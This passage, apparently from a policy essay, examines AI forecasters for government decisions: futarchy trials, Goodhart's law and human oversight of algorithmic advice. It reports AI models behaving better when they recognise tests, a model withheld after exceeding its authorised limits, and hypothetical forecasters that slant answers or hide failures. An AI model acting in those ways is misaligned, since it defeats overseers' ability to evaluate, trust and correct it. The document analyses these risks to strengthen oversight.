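### Sealed forecasts beside real decisions

The best test, according to Paleka, Goel and colleagues, is live forecasting, which means asking the system about events that haven't happened yet and waiting for the outcomes. Contests such as FutureEval already do this with general questions. A ministry could do it with its own decisions by having someone keep the forecasts from officials while they decide as usual. The system couldn't have learned the outcomes in advance, and the forecasts couldn't influence the officials' decisions.

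This test is least informative when the forecaster and the officials disagree, because only the forecast for the officials' choice can be scored. Those are also the only cases in which following the forecaster would have made a difference.

Suppose officials believe that the plans they choose have a 62% chance of success, while the forecaster gives those plans 48%. It would take about 50 such disagreements for the 14-point gap to equal two standard errors and show who was right. A ministry that made 40 decisions a year and disagreed with the forecaster on 10 of them would need five years, plus the time it takes for results to come in. The developers would have replaced the model long before then. Officials could test the forecaster much sooner on short-term questions, such as how many operations each hospital will cancel next month, but this would only measure its skill at short-term questions.

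Luck can distort the comparison if the ministry tests several forecasters at once. Many of its questions might depend on whether nurses go on strike. A forecaster whose predictions assume no strike will do well on all of them if none happens, and may beat a more careful one that allowed for both possibilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods, so that one event can't decide the result.

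### Futarchy in online organisations

The next step is to let forecasts determine some real decisions. Hanson writes in his Overcoming Bias post *My Best Idea* (2026) that decision markets need concrete trials to get the details right, and that few organisations would run such trials because their decisions are so political. Most of the exceptions are organisations that manage cryptocurrency projects.

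Optimism, which governs a family of linked blockchains, ran a trial in spring 2025. For each of 22 projects, traders forecast how much the value of users' deposits with the project on Optimism's blockchains would increase over 84 days if it received 100,000 of Optimism's own tokens. The five projects with the highest forecasts got the grants, and Optimism's usual grants council chose five from the same list for comparison. The traders used play money, but the best of them earned real rewards.

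Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten sign-ups, which left 430 forecasters. The markets and the council each picked five projects, two of which were the same. The markets' five gained about $32.5 million more than the council's, mainly because of one very successful project that the council had ranked sixth. The markets picked the two best performers and also the worst. With only three different projects on each side, this is very weak evidence. Even if the markets' three had all beaten the council's three, luck alone would produce that result one time in twenty.

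The prices greatly overestimated growth, forecasting a total of $239 million for the five winners, about $200 million too much. The project with the highest forecast, $59 million, gained nothing, apparently because of confusion about which deposits counted. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated forecasts, since nobody could lose anything, and that some traders were trying to influence the grants. Forecasts that are all too high can still rank projects usefully, but a government that had budgeted for $239 million would have been about $200 million short.

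The comparison with the council is disputed too. One respondent, apparently a council member, complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, and suggested that picking projects at random would be a fairer comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tested whether the grants caused any of the growth by comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth got a grant. The grants seemed to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for how fast each project had already been growing. The markets may have found projects that would have grown anyway.

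The company that ran the markets describes the same trial much more favourably. Its report, *InfoFi Domain*, claims a 219-fold improvement, based on growth of $61.50 per token for the markets and $0.28 for the council. But the council's $0.28 per token, on 500,000 tokens, is only $140,000. If its projects had grown by $1 million, still small next to the markets' $31 million, the ratio would have been about 31. A ministry that tests an AI forecaster should not let the supplier write the evaluation.

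According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), the program that calculated the prizes initially misread a 790% profit as 7.9, and Optimism had to correct the rankings.

A later pilot by the Uniswap Foundation, another cryptocurrency organisation, used real money. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 over five days to decide which of four lending projects should get $100,000. The winner then grew 11.8% more than expected. This is encouraging, but it is one result, and nobody can check the forecasts of what the losing projects would have done with the money. Geer also wants stronger safeguards against bias from insiders.

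### MetaDAO and an attempt to buy a decision

MetaDAO, an online organisation on the Solana blockchain, goes further and lets markets make all its decisions. As in Hanson's OldTek example, traders bet on the price of MetaDAO's token in two markets, one conditional on a proposal passing and the other on it failing. The proposal passes if the price is sufficiently higher in the first market. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* shows that the markets have approved the founders' pay and the hiring of Hanson as an adviser for 0.1% of the tokens.

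The best-known attempt at manipulation failed. Ben Hawkins, a trader, proposed to buy $50,000 of tokens from MetaDAO at below the market price. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* quotes a co-founder's account that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to push the proposal through and other traders pushed the price back. This fits Hanson's theory, although the co-founder has an interest in telling the story.

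*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* explains why the defence might not always work. If a proposal would give $1 million of a $50 million organisation's money to the person who proposed it, she stands to gain the whole million, while someone who owns 1% of the tokens stands to lose $10,000 and may not notice the proposal. Traders who don't own any tokens can bet against it, but they risk a loss if the proposal is better than it looks.

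These markets are also small. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million of trading since MetaDAO launched its second version in May 2024. A firm seeking a £200 million contract under Plan B could afford to spend many times that. It might not need to trade at all if it found a fault in the software. Neodyme's 2024 *Security Peer Review* of MetaDAO's trading program found a flaw that allowed one proposal to settle another. MetaDAO has since fixed it.

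Much of this would not carry over to a state. A country has no equivalent of MetaDAO's public token price. People who dislike MetaDAO's decisions can sell their tokens in minutes, but a patient on a waiting list has no similar way to avoid the effects of Plan A. Most of the people who bore the risks had chosen to, and Optimism had its results in 84 days. Even within cryptocurrency, well-known projects on MetaDAO's platform have kept ordinary voting as well, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*.

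These trials also provide little evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasters, because they tested markets. They are more useful for exposing practical mistakes, such as an unclear measure or a broken scoring program, before the mistakes do much harm. A charity or company could look for such mistakes by trying an AI forecaster on decisions it can easily reverse. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a suitably modest trial, in which a small research company uses conditional markets to choose projects for students.

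### Disasters too rare to test

Some supporters want AI forecasters to warn of tiny chances of enormous disasters, such as human extinction, but no trial could show that a forecaster is good at this.

If an event has a true rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without the event. If each year at one surgical centre counts as a case, a health service with 150 centres would need 20 years without a certain kind of fatal failure. Even that might not be enough, because centres that share software and suppliers are not independent cases. There haven't been 3,000 comparable cases of disasters that strike whole countries, and nobody could check a forecast of human extinction after it happened.

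Average scores make the problem worse. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on all the other questions gets a Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. One with no special skill on rare events and modest skill on the others gets about 0.10. A ministry that chose by this score would pick the second forecaster, which is worse at predicting disasters.

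A logarithmic score, the kind Metaculus uses, helps a little in testing forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to a disaster whose real chance is 1%. Its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.00008, compared with 0.01 for giving 60% to an event with even odds. On a logarithmic score, the two mistakes worsen the expected result by 0.014 and 0.020, so the first counts about 70% as much as the second. But the tester still has to wait for disasters that rarely happen.

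A tester could break a disaster into steps that happen more often. For example, a laboratory accident might have to infect someone, spread beyond the staff and then escape the health service's control. If each step has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined risk is 0.1%. The tester can check forecasts of the first step against many small accidents, but the later steps are harder to test because fewer accidents get that far. If the last two steps each have a 30% chance instead, the combined risk is 0.9%, nine times as high, and the tester could detect the difference only by studying accidents that had already infected someone.

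### From the test to real use

A forecasting system can pass every test and still do badly once a government follows it, partly because acting on forecasts changes the conditions they were tested under. In the earlier example, a signed agreement with the surgeons raised an overtime scheme's chance of success from 40% to 67%. If hospitals learn that a signed agreement improves the forecast, they will all get one, whether or not the surgeons mean to work evenings. The agreement is then no longer evidence that a scheme will succeed, and the real chance is back to 40%, but a system that learned from the old schemes will still forecast 67%.

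Opponents also have little reason to attack a test, because they would gain nothing. Once a £200 million contract depends on the forecast, a firm could pay for flattering articles about Plan B and wait for the forecaster to find them. Suppose the forecaster reads five such articles and treats each one as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.2. Its forecast for Plan B rises from 48% to 70%, above the 62% for Plan A. If it counted the five articles once, because they all came from one source, Plan B would reach only 53%. Testers can plant misleading articles themselves, but they will only try the tricks they think of. Optimism's experience with bots suggests that some people will make the effort even for small prizes.

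The forecaster may behave differently in a test than in real use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and misbehaved less when they did. Good behaviour in a test may therefore partly reflect a model's skill at spotting tests. The finding concerns general models, and nobody has shown that an AI forecaster slants its answers only when a government will act on them. But a backtest is easy to recognise, because someone must already know the answer. Sealed forecasts are safer in this respect, because the question can be the same whether or not anyone will act on the answer.

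Reading the model's reasoning might help officials catch a slanted forecast. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that the reasoning contains useful information, since their second model did much worse without it, but it may still leave out whatever decided the number. Testers can check for this by changing the evidence that the explanation relies on. If the explanation is that the surgeons' agreement is decisive, but the forecast for Plan A stays at 62% after the tester removes the agreement, the explanation is unreliable. Reading the reasoning may also become less useful as models advance, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor.

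Testing can still stop a faulty system in time. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to go ahead with the release, so the tests evidently mattered. But its testers had an easier task than a ministry's would, because they could see when the model overstepped its limits, whereas a forecaster that always gave Plan B three points too many would only look slightly inaccurate.

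## Whether public values can be written into a measure

Even a forecaster that passed every test would choose policies by the measure the government gave it. Supporters of AI futarchy expect people to keep control by choosing that measure. This works only if a number can capture most of what people care about. The evidence on whether it can is mostly argument and mathematics, plus one well-documented scandal over hospital waiting times.

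### Separating values from beliefs

Cowen's doubt about separating values from beliefs comes from a blog post, *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007). In the same post, he puts more weight on democracy's expressive role, which keeps up morale and holds a country together, than on its ability to find the best policies.

Suppose a voter opposes Plan B because private companies would run the new surgical centres. She says that companies cut corners, a belief about consequences that a forecaster could assess. But she might still object if she learned that patients would do just as well, because she thinks nobody should profit from illness. She has probably never had to work out how much of her objection is a belief and how much is a value.

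Hanson replied that he had never called the separation easy, and agreed that governments do important things besides choosing policies. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes democracy as a way of combining values and information, and would change only how it handles information.

The voter could try to add her objection to the welfare measure, since Hanson lets the measure count actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. But he also wants courts to strike down changes that merely force a policy through, such as a huge bonus for building one particular road. A judge would have to decide whether a penalty for private surgery expressed a value or disguised a belief, and Cowen doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the two. Hanson says that if the courts let such terms through, the worst outcome would be a return to something like ordinary democracy. That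 limits the danger, but futarchy would have stopped working.

People also find out what they value by arguing about particular cases, and a formula fixed in advance leaves less room for that. Hanson answers that judgements about particular cases contain mistakes, which a simple rule can smooth out, as a line drawn through scattered points does. This is a good reply if a ministry spends ten times as much on a patient whose story reaches the newspapers as on others, but not if the unusual judgement reflects something the formula left out, such as what a small hospital means to its village.

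Cowen later told a newspaper that he wouldn't want to use prediction markets "to run an entire government". In *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, Hanson replies that anyone could say the same about elections, because every institution is simpler than the problems it deals with. One of his readers pointed out that modern democracies indeed don't run entirely on elections, since they mix elected representatives with appointed experts and some direct votes. On that view, governments could make some decisions by forecast and the rest by other means.

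### The weights make the choice

Suppose an AI forecaster correctly predicts that policy X will add 2% to people's lifetime income and shorten the average life by 0.3 years. Policy Y will add 1% and leave life expectancy unchanged. X is better only if 0.3 years of life are worth less than the extra 1% of income, so a year must be worth less than about 3.3% of lifetime income. For someone who lives 80 years, that is about 2.7 times their average yearly income over their whole life.

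If the legislature values a year of life at 3%, the government adopts policy X, but at 4% it adopts policy Y. Whoever sets the figure therefore chooses the policy, and better forecasts can't settle that choice because both forecasts are already right.

Less obvious figures, such as the discount rate, matter just as much. If the lost years came 30 years after the extra income, and the measure discounted the future by 3% a year, the loss would count as only 0.12 years. X would then win unless a year of life was valued at more than about 8% of income. Few voters would realise that an argument about discount rates was about how many years of life to give up.

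In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson lists five ways of setting these trade-offs. The most conservative, and the most popular in his online polls, is to have an elected legislature amend a written formula. A more radical option is to make citizenship tradeable and maximise the total market value of all citizenships, land and other national assets. The country would then be run like an apartment complex whose owner wants to maximise rents, and the wishes of people who couldn't pay would presumably count for little.

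The other three options ask citizens directly. In the first, citizens choose between random packages of outcomes, and software fits a formula to their answers. In the second, each citizen submits a complete formula. In the third, proposed by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, citizens report every year, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their lives have gone.

Somebody still has to decide how to combine the answers. If three citizens value a year of life at 2%, 3% and 10% of income, two of them prefer X, but using their average of 5% would lead to Y. Merkle would add up everyone's reports, so a country could raise its score by having more people, even if they were all slightly less happy. An average would avoid that, but it would rise whenever the unhappiest people died or left. Hanson suspects that births and migration may pose some of the hardest choices in defining welfare.

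In *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman asks why the measure should be GDP when pollsters could ask people how happy they are. But happiness isn't a single number. Britain's statistics office asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, how happy and how anxious they felt the day before, and whether the things they do are worthwhile. A policy that gave people more worthwhile but more stressful work would improve some of these answers and worsen others.

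The weights also might not match what most people want. Hanson suggests that a government could appease groups powerful enough to overthrow it by giving more weight to outcomes they favour. This may be better than a coup, but the measure would then partly reflect who had power.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) quotes the usual wording, from Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

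The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days, and managers' results on waiting times counted towards their awards and pay rises. In May 2014 the department's inspector general reported on its hospital system in Phoenix. For a sample of 226 veterans, the official figures showed an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115 days. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting but were not on the official list.

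A measure can also mislead when nobody cheats. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an unrelated random error, and the errors vary as much as the true values do. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will score about 4.6 standard deviations above average, but its true value will be only about 2.3 above average, because it came top partly through luck. The plan will disappoint the government but still be much better than one picked at random.

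The result depends heavily on how common very large errors are. In the last row of the table, large errors follow a power law, with one plan in 100 having an error above 10 and one in 10,000 having an error above 100.

| Errors in the measure | True value of the best-scoring plan out of 2 | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Normally distributed | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Power law | 0.4 | 0.1 |

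All values are measured in standard deviations of true value above the average plan. With power-law errors, comparing 1,000 plans gives a worse result than comparing two, because the plan with the highest score is almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value is about average.

Several mathematical papers reach similar conclusions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, and raising it then does harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on training language models with a flawed reward, proves that in many cases optimising the measure is no better than not optimising at all.

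The result can be even worse if the measure has larger errors for bad options than for good ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs such a case, in which the goal is lowest when the measure is highest. Hospital plans could plausibly work this way, since managers who can't shorten real waits have the most reason to make the records look better.

Nobody knows which kind of error a national welfare measure would have. Survey noise is usually close to normally distributed. Loopholes are more worrying, because removing patients from a waiting list can change the figure far more than any realistic number of extra operations.

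Hanson accepts that futarchy would magnify errors in the measure, but replies that companies manage similar problems when they set targets for salespeople and plant managers, and that any government guided by crude statistics runs the same risk. He also points out that much already depends on GDP, yet most rich countries have kept corruption of the figure tolerable. As a further safeguard, several agencies could measure welfare separately, and the government could use the median. That would stop one corrupt agency from changing the result, but it would not have helped in Phoenix if every agency had relied on the hospitals' own records.

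The comparison with existing governments also ignores that AI can draft a thousand plans, which makes it far more likely that at least one has an enormous loophole. A government could limit the damage by comparing fewer plans, or by investigating any plan whose forecast looked too good.

### Goals that are hard to count

Some goals are much easier to measure than others, and the researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to widen the gap in how well we achieve them. His essay *What failure looks like* contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising the satisfaction people report with helping them live good lives. Machine learning can try enormous numbers of strategies and keep whatever improves a measure, but it has no similar way to pursue a goal that nobody can measure.

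Christiano imagines a police force that aims for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security. At first it achieves this by preventing crime, but eventually it hides its failures and discourages people from complaining. For a while, people fix such measures and ban the worst abuses. As the system gets more complicated, they need AI to fix the measures too, and that AI also works towards something easy to measure. No documented cases support these illustrations, which assume AI with far more influence than a forecaster that helps one ministry.

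Hanson thinks a welfare measure can include things that are hard to measure. He agrees that a teacher paid by test scores may neglect whatever the tests miss. But he argues that this happens because she doesn't want her pay to depend on noisy measures and because nobody can see where she puts her effort, and that neither is true of traders. For example, he would have independent commissions rank city centres around the world by beauty and put the median ranking into the measure. A government could also use slow, expensive measurements, because it would need them only to settle the bets.

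This is a good answer about the traders or AI forecasters. But teachers and hospital managers would still carry out the chosen policies, and they would know what the measure rewarded.

### Value choices disguised as calculations

If the ministry asked an AI forecaster whether X or Y was better, the system would need to put some value on a year of life. The ministry might receive only the answer "X", without the value used to reach it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses the term "values laundering" for cases like this, in which an AI system appears to settle a trade-off neutrally and so hides the choice of values inside it.

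The problem is older than AI. Cost-benefit analyses already contain a value for a life and a discount rate, and, as Caputo notes, scholars have also described scientific advice to governments as a kind of laundering. He proposes using AI to clarify these choices without making them. A tool would show legislators which assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on and how the conclusion would change under different ones. For X and Y, it could show that X is better only if a year of life is worth less than 3.3% of income, a claim legislators could debate without training in economics. The agency might still slant the explanation, so he suggests that independent reviewers check samples of the tools' explanations.

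Caputo also proposes three changes to American administrative law. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they relied on, with details such as its role, data, test results and responsible officials. If an update materially changed the system's decisions or the factors behind them, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. Courts would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if an independent body had verified that the agency met set auditing standards.

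The rule on updates would help expose laundering. If the implicit value of a year of life rose from 3% to 4% in a new version of the model, choices like the one between X and Y would change, and the agency would have to say so. The Dossier would help less, because Caputo's suggested contents don't include value weights, although he leaves the list open. An agency could document its forecaster's accuracy in detail without recording the figure that decided the policy. If the agency classed that figure as technical, the presumption in favour of audited systems could protect it from scrutiny. Adding the weights to the Dossier would take very little work.

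Futarchy would be more transparent here than governments usually are. Anyone could see the 3% in a published welfare formula, whereas ministers often trade lives against money without stating the rate they use. This advantage would shrink if the formula grew to hundreds of terms that only specialists could follow.

### Advice on what to want

Some supporters of AI futarchy also want the forecaster to advise people on their goals. It would predict how satisfied they would be with what they asked for, warn them of likely disappointment, and suggest other goals. This could be useful, because people often misjudge what will make them happy. A town that wanted its own hospital might learn that similar towns had been just as pleased with a fast bus to an existing one.

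But such advice could weaken people's control over their terminal goals. A forecast of satisfaction is a reason to change a goal only if the person ultimately wants satisfaction. Someone who campaigns to save a species she will never see wants the species to survive. If the system persuades her to take up a more satisfying cause, it has treated her terminal goal as only a means to satisfaction.

A system rewarded for satisfying users would also have a perverse incentive to persuade them to want less, since modest goals are easier to satisfy. Its record would be hard to check, because nobody would learn how satisfied people would have been with the goals they gave up.

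In *What Do I Want To Know?*, Hanson considers the worry that people are so mistaken about their values that they would ask the markets the wrong questions. He asks in reply why anyone should trust the critic to judge that. The same question applies to an AI adviser. Its record could show how well it predicts people's satisfaction, but not whether it knows what is worth wanting.

An AI system that gives advice on public goals doesn't by itself cross the line between setting goals and forecasting how to meet them, as long as people can ignore the advice. A system clearly crosses that line if it both shapes the welfare measure and uses it to select policies, because it could then recommend goals that are easy to forecast or that its favoured policies already meet. Hanson's proposal doesn't let markets define the welfare measure, and a government could similarly keep any AI system that advises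 on goals separate from the one that forecasts policies.

People can also examine their values without a forecast of their own satisfaction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" that showed which values people thought wiser in which circumstances. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is encouraging, but the exercise was about how ChatGPT should respond to people, and participants might have been less willing to accept a result that closed their local hospital.

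### Vetoes, limits and second thoughts

Defenders of a welfare measure don't claim that the first version would be right. One of their safeguards is to keep several measures separate, so that a policy has to raise income without lowering life expectancy. This would rule out X without anyone putting a price on a year of life. But most policies make something worse. If policies each had an even chance of improving or worsening each of ten unrelated measures, only about one in 1,000 would improve them all. A government would therefore have to allow small losses on some measures, and deciding how small would again require weighing the measures against each other.

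Side constraints, which rule out certain policies whatever their benefits, work best for things that people refuse to trade at all. Hanson suggests that courts could protect rights, and that the welfare measure could also include a large penalty for each violation. But a big enough rise in income would outweigh any fixed penalty. A firm limit avoids this, but it can lead the system to choose plans that only just meet it. If the law forbade plans that left more than 1% of patients waiting over a year, a search through a thousand plans might well select one that left 0.99% waiting.

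Hanson's market veto, which relies on next year's definition of welfare, is meant to catch faults that somebody spots early. It can't stop a policy whose harm will take five years to become obvious, unless traders expect the legislature to change the definition sooner. Hanson concedes that the veto might give more power to representatives who know in advance how the definition will change.

The remaining option is to revise the measure by vote. Hanson would start with something like GDP and let representatives propose amendments. Supporters of an amendment would point to real or imagined choices that the new version gets right and the old one gets wrong, and opponents would look for the reverse. For X and Y, this would at least make representatives argue about the actual policies before they settled on 3% or 4%. But they couldn't revise the measure too often. Traders bet on the definition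 in force at the time, so officials would have to keep calculating the old versions until those bets were settled. Even with AI forecasters that don't trade, the government would need the old figures to score their forecasts.

Revision also depends on people noticing that the measure has gone wrong, and the official figures may be the last place to show the problem. In Phoenix the figures looked acceptable, and the scandal became public largely because a doctor who had retired from the hospital system told reporters what was happening.

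## Whether human overseers could still say no

A government that followed AI forecasts would need officials who could recognise bad advice and were free to reject it. Many laws assume that such officials exist. The evidence on whether people can recognise and reject bad advice comes from trials with doctors, court records and experiments on persuasion, and almost none of it concerns ministers choosing policies.

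### What 41 oversight policies assume

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, and fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which roughly means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers other evidence.

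Green concludes that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies require of them. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Even officials with real discretion often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. In some studies, explanations meant to help people judge the advice made them trust wrong advice more. Training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own evidence should count against it.

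Part of the problem is that a government buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Oversight rules can also shift blame from a system to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In another of Green's cases, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, when sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the tool. But advice can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a health minister who would have picked Plan A anyway gains nothing from a forecast that favours it.

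### Doctors who got wrong advice

Green wrote before officials had language models to consult. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions.

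The doctors offered flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Some doctors may never have seen the flawed suggestions, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

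*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists that found a larger effect. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. A minister would also start out with some trust in an AI forecaster, because it had matched superforecasters in contests.

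Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were probably hurrying. Experts doing something close to their real job showed a much weaker effect or none. The Pakistani doctors were experts, but they were not treating real patients in the study, so the effect might be smaller in a hospital.

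The design of the system also affects how often people correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A ministry that demands a ten-page memo from anyone who disagrees with the forecast will therefore get fewer corrections.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1, whose answers contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

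The traffic light may work less well for policy forecasts. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the same errors in the other models. Spiro found that real forecasting errors often overlap between models, so the light could stay green when all of them were wrong.

### When saying no makes the decision worse

American judges sometimes overrule the risk tools that advise them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used such tools. Algorithmic advice can therefore work alongside human discretion.

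Most judges seem to overrule algorithms badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in an American city. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

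Whether overruling an AI forecaster helps depends on how accurate it already is. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 recommendations, correct 60% of the wrong ones and overturn 5% of the right ones.

| | System wrong 2% of the time | System wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers correct | 120 | 1,200 |
| Right ones that reviewers overturn | 490 | 400 |
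| Mistakes after the review | 570 | 1,200 |

These reviewers nearly triple the good system's mistakes and cut the poor system's by two fifths. They would reduce the good system's mistakes only if they overturned fewer than about 1.2% of its right answers. However, the table counts all mistakes equally, and one override that prevented a disaster could outweigh hundreds of small errors.

A government could let only its best judges overrule an algorithm, because judges decide enough cases for it to tell which of them are best. It couldn't do this with health ministers, who make only a few large decisions before leaving office.

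Advice also changes the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One plausible reason is that the recommendation protected the judge from blame if the defendant reoffended.

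If a plan failed, a minister would be much better protected from blame if she had followed the forecast than if she had overruled it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling a system should not harm a person's career. An agency could protect its caseworkers in this way, but no rule would stop the opposition from reading out in parliament the forecast a minister had rejected.

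### Less than five minutes for each decision

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose a government uses forecasts to make 10,000 decisions a week, such as which road repairs to fund or which clinics to inspect, and employs 20 people to review them. Each reviewer would have 500 decisions to check in a 40-hour week, which allows 4.8 minutes per decision, or 3.6 minutes if meetings and paperwork take up ten of those hours.

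A reviewer with under five minutes per decision can check that a form is complete, but can't examine why the system made its forecast. Giving every decision half an hour would take 125 reviewers. The original 20 could instead spend half an hour on each of 1,600 decisions chosen at random. If 2% of all the decisions were wrong, the sample would include about 32 of the 200 wrong ones. This would give the government a fair idea of the error rate, but it wouldn't protect the people affected by the other 168.

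Reviewers could concentrate on forecasts that the system marks as uncertain. They would find more mistakes per hour, but they would miss those in high-confidence forecasts, where mistakes are harder to notice.

### A cabinet with a few large choices

A cabinet that makes ten large decisions a year has weeks to consider each one. It can question surgeons, order a second analysis or send both hospital plans back, so the trials with doctors and the bail data are a poor guide to how well a cabinet would use its veto.

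Ministers are also rarely specialists, and they see too few cases to learn when the forecaster tends to be wrong. Their departments may lose the staff who could tell them. Green cites research showing that skills decline when a machine takes over part of a job. If the ministry stops employing hospital analysts because forecasts cost only a few dollars, the minister can still reject a forecast but will have nobody who knows when to do so.

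Suppose, as before, that the ministry alone picks the better of two plans 55% of the time and the forecaster 65%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the forecaster is right about 60% of the time. The ministry is right in the other 40% or so, and the minister would gain a lot if she could tell which disagreements those were.

Her case for overruling the forecast is strongest when she has information the forecaster lacks. For example, the surgeons' union may have told her privately that its members won't work evenings. Where confidentiality allows, she can give the forecaster that information and run the forecast again. If the forecast for Plan A stays at 62%, her staff should find out why before she accepts it.

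*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less blindly on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Ministers could easily write down their own estimates for both plans before opening the forecast, which would also give them a record to compare with the forecaster's later. The same paper notes that explanations reduce blind reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Staff can quickly check a claim that 12 of 20 similar schemes failed, but not a claim about how surgeons will feel in two years.

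### A forecaster that argues its case

An explanation can also persuade people who haven't checked it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person for around 14 minutes.

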